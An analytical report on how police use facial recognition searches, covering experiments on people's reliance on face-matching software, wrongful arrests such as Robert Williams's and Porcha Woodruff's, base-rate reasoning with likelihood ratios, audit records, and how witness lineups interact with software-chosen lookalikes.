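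In the first experiment, 53 people worked with software that they knew was right about 97.6% of the pairs (82 of 84). A verdict from software that accurate has a likelihood ratio of about 41, compared with 3 for a person who is right 75% of the time. If the two disagree and their mistakes are independent, the odds by Bayes' rule are about 14 to 1 that the software is right. An ordinary person should therefore nearly always accept the software's verdict, unless the pair is unusually clear.

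With the software's verdicts, the participants' accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, still far below the software's own. On average they must have overruled 12 to 14 of its 82 correct verdicts, and they did not reliably catch its two mistakes. Their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than for the same pairs without a verdict when the software wrongly called two people the same, and 5 points lower when it wrongly called one person two different people.

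The other experiments varied the software's accuracy and the information people had about it:

| Software | Software's accuracy | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75% | 83% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76% | 87% |
| Accuracy known | 92.9% | 77% | 84% |
| Accuracy not known | 92.9% | 74% | 81% |
| Mistakes on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75% | 83% |
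| Mistakes on hard pairs | 90.5% | 77% | 83% |
| Weak, accuracy known | 54.8% | 74% | 74% |
| Weak, accuracy not known | 54.8% | 76% | 75% |

With good software, people were more accurate than they were unaided but less accurate than the software alone. Showing them the score as well made no reliable difference. The weak software, which was barely better than chance, did not measurably reduce their accuracy, even when they had read only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They seem to have worked out from the faces that it was unreliable, rather than following it blindly.

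The best evidence of automation bias in the strict sense comes from the software that made mistakes on easy pairs. Without help, at least 89% of people had judged each of these pairs correctly, and over 95% had for most of them. Software that is right 90.5% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 10, so people should have relied on their own judgment for pairs this clear. Their accuracy still fell when they saw the software's wrong verdict, though less than on the hard pairs.

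The same group of people can therefore rely too little on software overall but too much on it for particular pairs. In the first experiment, overruling correct verdicts caused far more errors than accepting wrong ones, because 82 verdicts were correct and only two were wrong. The participants' own judgements were still useful. Other researchers have found that a weighted average of separate human and machine judgements can be more accurate than either alone. Participants who had to combine the two in their heads lost that advantage.

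Reviewers have less reason to defer to the software when working from a police candidate list than they did in these experiments. In the experiments, a "same" verdict from the best software was right about 98% of the time, because half the pairs matched and the software could also answer "different". A candidate list always ranks someone first, even when the person sought isn't in the database, so a reviewer who treats first place as a "same" verdict will trust it far too much.

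A well-tested score can be much stronger evidence than an ordinary reviewer's opinion, as a top score between 0.85 and 0.90 was in the National Physical Laboratory's test on sharp photos. But if the reviewer says "match" mainly because of such a score, the officer should not treat the score and the opinion as two separate findings.

### Trust, haste and the form of the advice

People who trust the software gain more from its correct verdicts and lose more from its mistakes. When 160 Americans worked with simulated software that was right 95% of the time, their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. The 130 who had said beforehand that they trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who had not. But on the two pairs the software got wrong, those who trusted it averaged 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for the others. Both groups had averaged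 about 1.55 out of two on similarly difficult pairs without a verdict from the software.

Of the 160 participants, 74 equalled or beat the software's accuracy, and 15 of those got every pair right. The successful participants tended to be good at matching faces already and to trust the software. Choosing staff for both traits might therefore help, but this test was easier than most, and the researchers found the pattern only when they looked through the results afterwards.

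Participants knew that the software was 95% accurate, yet 79% of them expected to score lower than that with its help. Their confidence in their own ability with faces was not reliably related to their scores, so it is a poor guide to when they should overrule the software.

Experience with accurate software can also make people less watchful. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, people who first completed a round in which the software was always right relied on it more afterwards and made more mistakes when it began to go wrong. Police operators, who may hear mainly about successful searches, could develop the same habit.

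In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people looked at 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, saw a verdict from software they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Comparing the two answers shows how often people changed their minds and whether they were right to do so.

| Time to look | Correct before the verdict | Correct after the verdict | Answers reversed |
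|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People in a hurry made more mistakes and relied more on the software, which nearly eliminated the difference between the three conditions. Hurrying did not reliably make them accept more of the software's errors, but each condition included only two such errors. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces found the same general pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

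The published counts also show that people were only slightly more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice. When the software contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. The software was right in roughly nine out of ten of these disagreements, so someone who always switched would have scored 92.3%, compared with the 79% that people achieved.

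People were much more willing to switch their answers when they had been guessing than when they had been sure. That is sensible up to a point, but 26% of the first answers they called "definite" were wrong. After they saw the software's verdict, they gave "definite" answers to 44% of pairs, up from 34%. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since their answers had become more accurate. But it came from the software, so an officer who hears only that the reviewer is "definitely" sure cannot tell how much of the certainty comes from the faces.

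The photos were gone by the time the verdict appeared, so participants, unlike police reviewers, could not look again at a detail that might have settled the disagreement. The experiment therefore could not test whether a second look would have made them better at spotting the software's mistakes.

In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 students believed they were working with three different programs, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. All three were the same program, which was right about 93% of the time. The students did about equally well with each, so the stated accuracy had little effect, whereas it seemed to matter in the experiments with masks. Perhaps people rely on such a figure more when they can see less of the face, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

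In another experiment, 75 people saw either the verdict alone or the verdict with a percentage for how similar the faces were. The percentage raised accuracy by about one point, and all of the gain came on pairs the software had judged correctly. When the software was wrong, people did no better with the percentage, and possibly slightly worse, but were more likely to call their answers "definite". In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, scores made people more careful about borderline pairs.

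A similarity score shown as a percentage is easy to mistake for a probability. On the scale that Kokje and colleagues used, the software called two photos a match only if their similarity was above roughly 60%. It would therefore have labelled a pair with 55% similarity a mismatch, but someone who read 55% as a probability would have thought a match slightly more likely than not.

People's accuracy in that experiment was 29 points lower when the software was wrong than when it was right. The difference overstates the harm that wrong advice does, because software tends to fail on pairs that people also find hard. Carragher and Hancock avoided this problem by comparing accuracy on the same pairs with and without a verdict, and found much smaller effects.

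### Confessions, names and other case details

Case information can sway even experts. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and David Charlton, six fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, though the percentage is rough because so few examiners took part. In a later study, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

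A confession or plea bargain doesn't change the pattern in a fingerprint or DNA sample. A court may weigh a confession as evidence of guilt, but if the confession has already influenced the examiner's judgment of a match, a false one can appear to have scientific backing.

The same kind of influence can affect how people judge faces. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2009 experiment in which mock investigators compared photos of four suspects with a computer-made likeness of the offender. The researchers picked one suspect at random and told the investigators that two eyewitnesses had implicated that person. The investigators thought this suspect matched the likeness best. In a 2002 experiment, people judged an adult and a child to look more alike if they believed the two were parent and child. This belief affected their ratings more than actual relatedness did.

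A matching name can have a similar effect. In four experiments with a total of 274 people, participants checked whether the name on an identity card matched a database record and then whether the faces matched. They were more likely to say the faces showed the same person if the names had matched, although they knew the two checks were unrelated. Checking the card's expiry date did not have this effect. In the first experiment, a matching name also seemed to make people more lenient about the next person's face, which suggests that some of the effect was a general tendency to answer "match".

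These experiments and the mask experiments produced different results on image quality. Heavily pixelated photos made people less accurate but did not make a matching name more influential. Stewart and Kukucka cite other research in which case details affected examiners more when fingerprints or bite marks were hard to judge. A poor surveillance still may therefore make reviewers more open to suggestion from some kinds of information but not others. Police do not know the name of the man in the still, but other details that seem to fit, such as a candidate's address near the crime, might influence reviewers much as a matching name does.

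### Random scores and a random criminal record

Most of the experiments with faces used single pairs, but Stewart and Kukucka tested how scores and case details affect judgments of short candidate lists. They showed 149 American adults with no special training two lists of three candidates each. The probes were surveillance pictures of suspects from real investigations. For the candidates, the researchers used a reverse image search to find online photos of people who somewhat resembled the suspects. These people were all presumably innocent, so both lists were target-absent.

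One list showed three white men and concerned an armed robbery. The researchers randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which appeared beside the faces. The other list showed three Black men and concerned a robbery. The researchers randomly assigned each man a different background: a history of similar crimes and a recent release on parole, imprisonment on the date of the robbery, or past service in the US Coast Guard. Participants rated how much each candidate looked like the probe, from 1 to 7. Then they picked the man they thought had committed the crime or answered "none of them".

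| Information beside the face | Average likeness (1 to 7) | Share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

From the list with scores, 74% of people chose somebody, and 57% did so from the list with personal details. All of the men they chose were innocent. The faces were not especially close matches. In a trial run with students, none of the six candidates had an average likeness above 3.73 out of 7.

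The scores clearly affected the ratings but had no visible effect on the choices. This is odd, because people should tend to choose the face they think looks most similar. Some participants may have treated the score as a hint about what rating to give, without seeing the face differently. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Only 110 people chose somebody from this list, so the true share choosing the top-scoring face could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%.

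The criminal record raised the ratings only slightly, and the overall effect of personal details on ratings fell just short of statistical significance. But the man with the record received 43 of the 84 wrong choices, compared with the 28 he would have received in an even split.

Of the participants who chose somebody, 22 still picked the man whose prison alibi meant he could not have been at the scene. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive people noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. That is quite likely, because participants did very badly on a final memory test, which asked them which of six statements about the candidates were true. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude everybody else, but kept them because so few would have remained.

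Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention normally weakens effects like these, so the true influence of a record may be larger. But inattention could also have raised the number of people who chose somebody, if some were clicking on a face just to finish. The figures of 74% and 57% are therefore less certain than the finding that the record led to extra choices.

The experiment cannot show that a criminal record is more influential than a score. The list with records showed only Black faces and the list with scores only white ones, and 69% of the participants were white. The record may have influenced them more because faces of another ethnicity are harder to compare. Each person also saw only one list of each type. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first, so his higher ratings could have come from the score, his position, or both.

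None of the participants was a professional. Stewart and Kukucka doubt that professionals would be immune, and cite a 2019 experiment in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. In any case, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed a formal course. However, there is some evidence that examiners are more cautious than untrained people about declaring a match, which would prevent some wrong choices whatever the screen displays.

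The scores and records were random and the right man was never on the list, so using them could only make participants do worse. Real scores would have helped some people find the right man on lists that included him. A real record of robberies also makes a man somewhat more likely to have committed another, and participants had to say who committed the crime, so it was not foolish to consider it. How much weight a record deserves depends on the other candidates. Nearly everybody in a gallery of custody photos has some history with the police, so a previous arrest distinguishes a candidate much less than it would among the general public.

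## What investigators do with a chosen candidate

After a reviewer chooses a face, a detective has to decide what else to find out before arresting anyone. British forces must treat the result as intelligence and look for corroboration, and American guidance is similar. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) quotes a model policy from the US Justice Department under which a search result alone does not give police probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest.

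Michael King, a biometrics researcher, wrote his report for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a theft he didn't commit. It was the first wrongful arrest involving facial recognition to become public in the United States. Williams's lawsuit produced sworn testimony and internal records that show how police got from the shop's camera footage to arresting him in his driveway.

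### How the examiner chose Robert Williams

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The thief stayed for two minutes, mostly with his back to the cameras, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), in which Williams's lawyers, some from the American Civil Liberties Union, set out his claims. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police and asked for a facial recognition search.

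Jennifer Coulson, an examiner with the state police, picked one still and cropped out the other people. King estimates that the thief's face was 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Untrained people made many mistakes with faces that size in Merino and colleagues' experiment. Software companies told King that false matches become much more likely below 35 pixels, even when the lighting and pose are good. This face was in shadow, under a cap and at an angle to the camera.

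Coulson searched about 49 million images, including mugshots and both current and expired driving licence photos. Rank One's and NEC's algorithms each returned 243 candidates, as they do whenever they return any. She also searched the FBI's system, which returned no candidates. Rank One's algorithm ranked an expired licence photo of Williams ninth, while NEC's did not list him at all. Neither algorithm listed his current licence photo, although it was among the images searched.

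In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson said she usually compares about the first 25 candidates if the probe is clear and up to about 150 if it is poor. She could not remember how many she had compared in this case. She writes up only the comparisons that produce a lead, so there is no record of whether any of the other 485 candidates looked just as convincing. The scores appeared below the photos, but she said she did not look at them.

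Coulson had trained in face comparison with the FBI and a private company. She testified that she "loved" the tip of Williams's nose, the pattern of his facial hair and several other features. But in her notes from 2019, she rated the still "poor" and recorded that eight of the 13 features on her checklist were at least partly hidden, mostly by the cap.

She knew that Williams was missing from NEC's list but did not act on it, and she did not check whether the photo was from his current licence. State police procedure did not require her to do either. King argues that the absence of the current photo should have been an obvious sign that the match was doubtful.

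That absence was evidence against the match, though perhaps not strong evidence, because a search with such a poor still could easily miss the right person's photo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a man's old photo makes the list, his newer photo also does 60% of the time if he is the right man and 30% of the time if he is a lookalike. The newer photo's absence then has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 70, or about 0.6, which would lower a 50% chance of a correct match to 36%. Williams's absence from NEC's list probably meant less. King thinks NEC's algorithm, which dated from about 2011, could hardly handle such an image, so it might have missed the real thief as well.

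The size of the list was a better reason for doubt. Even if the thief was certainly one of the 243 people on Rank One's list, each would have had a 0.4% chance of being the thief if all were equally likely. If Williams's ninth place justified raising his chance to 2%, and Coulson's comparison had a likelihood ratio of 20, his chance would still have been only 29%. A ratio of 20 seems generous for a face this small.

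### How a lead became a "hit"

Coulson emailed her lead report to a more senior colleague, who approved it four minutes later. The report then went to Detroit with a warning in capitals that it was "not a positive identification" and not probable cause to arrest. It did not include the similarity score, the other candidates or any note that the search had not returned Williams's newer photo.

| Who | What they had | What they passed on |
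|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 486 candidates with ranks and scores | A lead report showing the still and one licence photo |
| Senior colleague | The lead report | Approval |
| Detroit's intelligence unit | The lead report | The same report, with no comparison of its own |
| Detective | The lead report, the video and Williams's current licence photo | A warrant request reporting "a hit" |
| Magistrate | The warrant request, without the video | An arrest warrant |

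At each step, the next person had less information for judging how likely the match was to be wrong. The detective could have asked for more, but Coulson testified that nobody in Detroit ever contacted her about the lead.

The detective who took over the case in May 2019 tried to arrange for shop staff to view photos. When that failed, he showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had only watched the footage, and she picked Williams. Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft. The ACLU complaint alleges that the detective did not look into where he had been.

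The detective also had evidence that did not depend on facial comparison. According to the complaint, he believed the same man had probably stolen from other shops, and police had linked those thefts to a licence plate that had no connection to Williams. The warrant request did not mention the plate. A thief may borrow a car, so the plate could not clear Williams, but it should have lowered the probability that he was the right man.

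In April 2019 the Detroit police's intelligence unit began requiring a second trained examiner to review each lead, and in September the police stopped using facial recognition for non-violent thefts. But the April rules did not require anyone to review earlier leads, and the warrant for Williams stayed in force.

Officers arrested Williams on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face and told them it was not him, and they could see that he was right. By then, people had compared photos of him with the still or the video at least three times and accepted the match each time.

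Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later. The account of the detective's work comes mainly from Williams's lawyers, and in the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) the city settled without admitting liability. But James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, had already called the investigation "sloppy". He also guessed that police would misidentify people about 96% of the time if they relied on the technology alone. If that was roughly right, a detective would need independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to give a lead an even chance of being correct.

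### Three arrests far from the scene

Police arrested Jalil Richardson after a search produced what they called an "85 percent match", although he lived 400 miles from the crime scene. Such a score does not mean an 85% chance that the match is right. Police did not establish where Richardson was on the day of the crime, although his location would have been far more informative than the score.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link Angela Lipps to a series of bank frauds. She lived in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. A detective compared her licence photo and social media pictures with the suspect and judged that they looked alike. Lipps spent over five months in jail before police and prosecutors had bank records, obtained by her lawyer, that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Investigators could have sought those records before the arrest.

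Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, who lived in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. He was held for nine hours, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force said that officers had visually checked the facial recognition match themselves. They had not established whether he had any connection to Milton Keynes or where he was at the time of the burglary.

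Distance matters because a national gallery contains many people who live far from any given crime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of the people who commit burglaries in a town live more than 100 miles away, compared with 80% of the people in the gallery. Learning that a candidate lives that far away should divide the odds that he is the burglar by 16, which would lower a 50% chance to about 6%. The adjustment should be smaller for crimes like bank fraud, because some fraudsters travel widely.

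A candidate's address affects only the initial probability that they are the right person, before anyone checks their movements. A phone record or a shift at work can raise or lower that probability much further. The detective has to look for evidence that could show the candidate was elsewhere, because a search only for signs of guilt will fail to rule out many wrong candidates.

### Why a second look adds little

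The visual checks in the Lipps and Choudhury cases repeated the judgment that had produced the lead, although they may have felt like corroboration. If the reviewer picked an innocent person, that person is probably a very good lookalike, and an officer who compares the same two pictures is likely to make the same mistake.

If an officer accepts 95% of the correct candidates a reviewer sends and 80% of the wrong ones, the officer's agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. It raises a 30% chance that the candidate is correct to 34%. Phone records as strong as those in the earlier example would raise the same 30% to about 98%.

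A second look helps more if the officer has something new to look at. The video may show how tall the thief was or how he walked, and a recent photo of the candidate may show a beard or tattoo that the thief lacked. The Detroit detective had the video and Williams's current licence photo, but he did not have to explain in writing why they supported the match.

### What inspectors found in British forces

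British police have reported few wrongful arrests of this kind, but their investigators have some of the same weaknesses. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary of a report from November 2026). Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators were more likely to request searches, so the results may go most often to the officers least inclined to question them.

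Inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and acted inappropriately, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Big Brother Watch goes further, reporting that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate. The group itself calls the result a "probability score", a misreading that even critics of the technology can easily make. Inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

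At the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

Those answers came from only 13% of eligible users. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, in which case the other 87% could know even less, but it is also possible that those who replied know less than the rest. Some of those who recalled no recent training may have had a thorough course two years earlier. The Home Office describes the people who run the searches as specially trained. The survey does not contradict that, but it suggests that many of them are still unsure of a basic point after their training.

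An officer may know that a match is not evidence for a court and still believe that matches are nearly always right. To find out whether users believe this, the Home Office could ask them how many of every 100 leads they send correctly identify the person sought and compare their answers with the true figure, though few forces have the records to calculate it.

American agencies have trained their users even less. The Government Accountability Office's 2023 review found little formal training at the FBI. It also found that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches without requiring any training in facial recognition. The ACLU complaint alleges that the Detroit detective on the Williams case had never learned how the technology works or how to judge a lead from it.

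### The case for the police

Facial recognition gives investigators names they might never find otherwise. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) credits it with arrests and cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without the technology and typically minutes with it. Police also use it to identify missing people and bodies. HMICFRS found that the technology had reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media, which spares some people from public exposure.

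Older methods, such as public appeals and officers' memories, have a base-rate problem too. If a newspaper prints a blurred still and 100,000 people see it, some of them will probably know a man who looks like the thief, and the police will receive his name with no score or rank. A fair assessment of facial recognition would compare its wrong leads with those from the older methods for the same kinds of crime.

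The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, whose office has long run a large facial recognition system, says that results are "never 'matches'" and blames wrongful arrests on the people who misuse the results. The Williams case largely supports this. King agrees that the software did what the state police had set it up to do, which was to find people who looked somewhat like the thief. The warning on the lead report was also accurate, and a detective who followed it would have needed much more evidence before seeking a warrant.

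But the people who choose the system's settings are also users. Michigan's system returned full candidate lists from a still that the state's examiner rated poor. King recommends an automatic quality check to keep such images out of the search, and commercial systems usually include one that an agency can adjust or switch off. A check strict enough to reject a face with 20 pixels between the eyes would have prevented Williams's arrest without relying on the detective's judgment. Police would also lose some correct leads, and nobody has measured how many such leads come from images this bad.

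Arrest counts are weak evidence of success, because an arrest shows only that officers acted on a lead. On the day police arrested Williams, the arrest would have counted in the technology's favour. Inspectors found that British forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) lists one force's use of the searches against thieves and burglars as "untested". The searches may still work, and fast identification is an advantage when the candidate is right.

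### Why known cases do not give an error rate

In May 2023 King knew of five documented wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition searches, all of Black men. About 15 cases are now known. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the counts of wrongful arrests and of all arrests that followed such searches are both incomplete.

A case becomes known only if the person learns that police used facial recognition, can show their innocence, and finds an interested lawyer or journalist. Many defendants never learn how police first got their names. In a court brief, ACLU (2024) cites a *Washington Post* investigation whose headline reports that police "seldom disclose" their use of the technology. Some innocent people may have pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail.

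The number of arrests that followed these searches is equally unclear, so the 15 known errors are compatible with very different error rates. In one hypothetical case, there have been 10,000 arrests and no errors beyond those 15, so 0.15% of the arrests were wrong. In another, there have been 1,000 arrests and the public hears of one error in 20, so 30% were wrong.

Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not show how often reviewers choose the wrong person. A police force whose reviewers produce many wrong leads could still discard them all after a phone call. It would then make fewer wrongful arrests than a force that receives only a few wrong leads but arrests everyone its reviewers identify.

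The cases do not prove base-rate neglect either. The word "hit" in Detroit's warrant request suggests that the detective thought the match was strong, but he may have used the word out of habit or trusted the security contractor. He may have doubted the lead and sought a warrant anyway because he wanted to close the case. To show neglect, researchers would need to know what probability he gave the lead and what he had been told about how often such leads are right.

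Police forces could test for base-rate neglect by asking detectives to write down the chance that a lead is right before they follow it up. If leads rated at 90% prove correct only 40% of the time, the detectives are overconfident. If they also rate leads from sharp and blurred stills equally at 90%, although far fewer leads from blurred stills prove correct, they are probably judging by the likeness and ignoring the base rate.

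### Which records would give a rate

To calculate how often its leads are wrong, a force would need to log every search, including those where the reviewer picked nobody. For each lead, the log should include the image quality, the gallery, the candidate's rank and score, and the result of the follow-up, which should be based on evidence other than the face.

Many leads would remain unresolved. Suppose other evidence confirms 300 out of 1,000 leads and refutes 100, while detectives drop the remaining 600 without learning whether they were right. The share of wrong leads could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Following up a random sample of the dropped leads would narrow that range with modest effort, but officers would need a good reason to keep investigating people they no longer suspect.

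British police forces already have a partial framework for such a log. They make more than 300,000 search requests a year, and national rules require them to audit 1% of their records, which would be about 3,000 searches. If half of those searches had produced leads, and auditors could find out whether each lead was right, they could estimate what share were wrong to within about 2.5 percentage points.

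LBC reports how the 43 forces in England and Wales did on the existing requirement:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The 12 forces that met the requirement could start recording outcomes now, but their figures might not apply to the rest, since forces that keep good records may also investigate more carefully. Forces also differ in how much they search. Two made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. In Detroit, the settlement with Williams required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit should show how many of these warrants police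 obtained, but not how many leads detectives dropped before asking for one.

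## What a witness identification adds after a facial recognition search

A security contractor picked Robert Williams from a photo lineup before Detroit police arrested him. In this kind of lineup, a witness looks at photos of one suspect and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, police usually treat the choice as new evidence from a separate source.

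A witness identification made after a facial recognition search is only partly independent of the search. The software picked the suspect from a huge gallery because he looked like the offender, while the lineup fillers only had to look roughly like the suspect or fit the witness's description. A witness who picks the face most like the offender's may therefore pick the same person the software did, whether or not he is the offender.

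### The lineup that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest

On January 29, 2023, a man told Detroit police that a robber had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent several hours with a woman who seemed to be the robber's accomplice, and he described her as slim. The next day a woman returned his phone to a petrol station, and the officer on the case, LaShauntia Oliver, got stills of her from the station's cameras. A search with the stills returned 73 candidates, according to the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. An investigator narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice.

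The victim then picked Woodruff from a photo lineup. The detective who prepared it had used a 2015 mugshot, not the photo the search had returned. Oliver asked the victim whether he was sure, and he said yes. She looked at Woodruff's criminal history and requested a warrant.

Officers arrested Woodruff on February 16. She was eight months pregnant, and Oliver saw at once that she could not be the woman in the video. Woodruff still spent about ten hours in jail, and the charges against her remained in place until March 7.

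The victim's choice could have been useful evidence, because he had seen the woman in person and might have remembered details that the cameras missed. But he had also told police that he became very tired while drinking with her and passed out, and suggested she might have drugged him.

Police also had a lead that did not come from the search. They had caught a man driving the stolen car, and when they showed him a picture of the woman, he called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. The victim also knew her as Trinidad. The name might have been false, but the man's Facebook friends list could have led police to her.

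Woodruff lost her lawsuit against Oliver in August 2025. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that Oliver lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

### Counting the resemblance twice

In odds form, the two pieces of evidence combine like this:

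odds after both = odds before the search × likelihood ratio of the search result × likelihood ratio of the witness's choice

The likelihood ratio for the witness identification should compare how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect with how often they pick an innocent one *whom a search selected*. An investigator who treats the search result and the identification as independent will instead use the rate for ordinary innocent suspects.

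In *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, Cohen, Starns and colleagues give the example of a witness with a good memory who picks a guilty suspect 46% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 15. If a facial recognition lead has a 20% chance of being right, the odds are 1 to 4. The witness's pick raises them to about 15 to 4, a probability of 79%.

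But the 3% rate applies to an innocent suspect who looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. If the witness would pick an innocent close lookalike 23% of the time, the ratio falls from 15 to 2, and the probability that the suspect is the offender is 33%. The suspect's resemblance to the offender had already raised the odds when the search and the reviewer selected this person, so using the ratio of 15 counts it twice.

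In the worst case, the innocent suspect looks exactly like the offender in the still, and the witness remembers nothing that the still does not show. The witness is then as likely to pick the innocent suspect as the offender, so the ratio is 1 and the lineup adds no evidence.

### Lineups with lookalikes from larger galleries

Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes, and Argueta and colleagues tested whether this leads witnesses to make more mistakes. They recruited 104 students and used mugshots of eight Black men as the "offenders". To learn a man's face, each student studied one photo of him, then sorted eight more photos into those that showed him and those that did not. After a minute's break, the student saw a lineup of six photos, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man they had studied. Each student did this for six men.

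Some lineups included another photo of the right man. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the top-ranked wrong person from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. Every lineup for a given man used the same five fillers, the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the gallery of 5,000. Students who picked somebody rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick |
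|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right man | 54.90% | 14.71% | 30.39% | 7.46 |
| Wrong man from 500 images | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% | 5.80 |
| Wrong man from 5,000 images | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% | 5.44 |
| Wrong man from 24,000 images | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% | 6.18 |

Students picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery, a statistically significant difference. The likelihood ratio for picking the suspect was therefore about 6.7 with the smallest gallery, 6.3 with the middle one and 2.7 with the largest.

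If all six people in a lineup resemble the offender equally, an innocent suspect should get about 17% of the choices. The innocent suspect got 20% with the two smaller galleries, so those lineups were nearly fair, but 32% with the largest gallery.

About a third of the students changed their minds during at least one lineup. Excluding those lineups gave similar results, with false identification rates of 6.73%, 7.69% and 18.27%.

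The evidence on confidence is weaker. Argueta and colleagues conclude that people became more confident in their mistakes as the gallery grew, but average confidence was reliably higher for the largest gallery only when compared with the 5,000-image gallery, not the 500-image one. The averages also include students who picked a filler, so they do not show how confident people were when they picked the lookalike. Students who picked somebody were clearly more confident when the right man was in the lineup, so confidence still carried some information.

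The result for the largest gallery comes from 21 choices of six lookalikes, so one or two unusually convincing faces could account for much of the increase. The researchers had also replaced two of the eight men before testing that gallery, which might help explain why students picked fillers more often too, although this increase was not statistically significant. The lineups with the right man came from the earlier phase, so the ratio of 2.7 compares partly different men and different students.

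The experiment involved no crime. The students learned each face from photographs and saw the lineup a minute later, whereas a real witness may have glimpsed a frightening stranger days before. All the men pictured were Black, and the researchers did not record the students' ethnicity, so the study cannot show whether the effect differs between groups.

Real galleries are much larger, which should make the lookalikes more convincing. But police often search with a poor-quality still, and the top candidate may resemble the still more than he resembles the offender. A witness who saw the offender clearly might reject that candidate more easily than the students rejected theirs.

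### How often the suspect in a lineup is guilty

Lineups also have a base rate, which is the share of lineups in which the suspect is the offender. Police do not usually know it, but in 2016 psychologists led by John Wixted found a way to estimate it. In a fair lineup, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as they pick any one filler. If they pick suspects much more often than that, some of the suspects must be guilty. The researchers fitted a statistical model to witnesses' choices and confidence ratings in robbery lineups in Houston, and estimated that about 35% of the suspects were guilty.

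Cohen and colleagues checked the method on more than 10,000 decisions from experiments in which the right answers were known. It worked well for fair lineups but could fail badly when the suspect stood out. Using it on lineups built around facial recognition candidates would be risky, because it might count choices of a lookalike as recognition of the offender.

The Houston results are also a good argument for lineups. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*, the model estimated that high-confidence identifications were about 97% accurate, even though most suspects were innocent. Nobody should assume the same accuracy when a computer has picked the suspect for looking like the offender.

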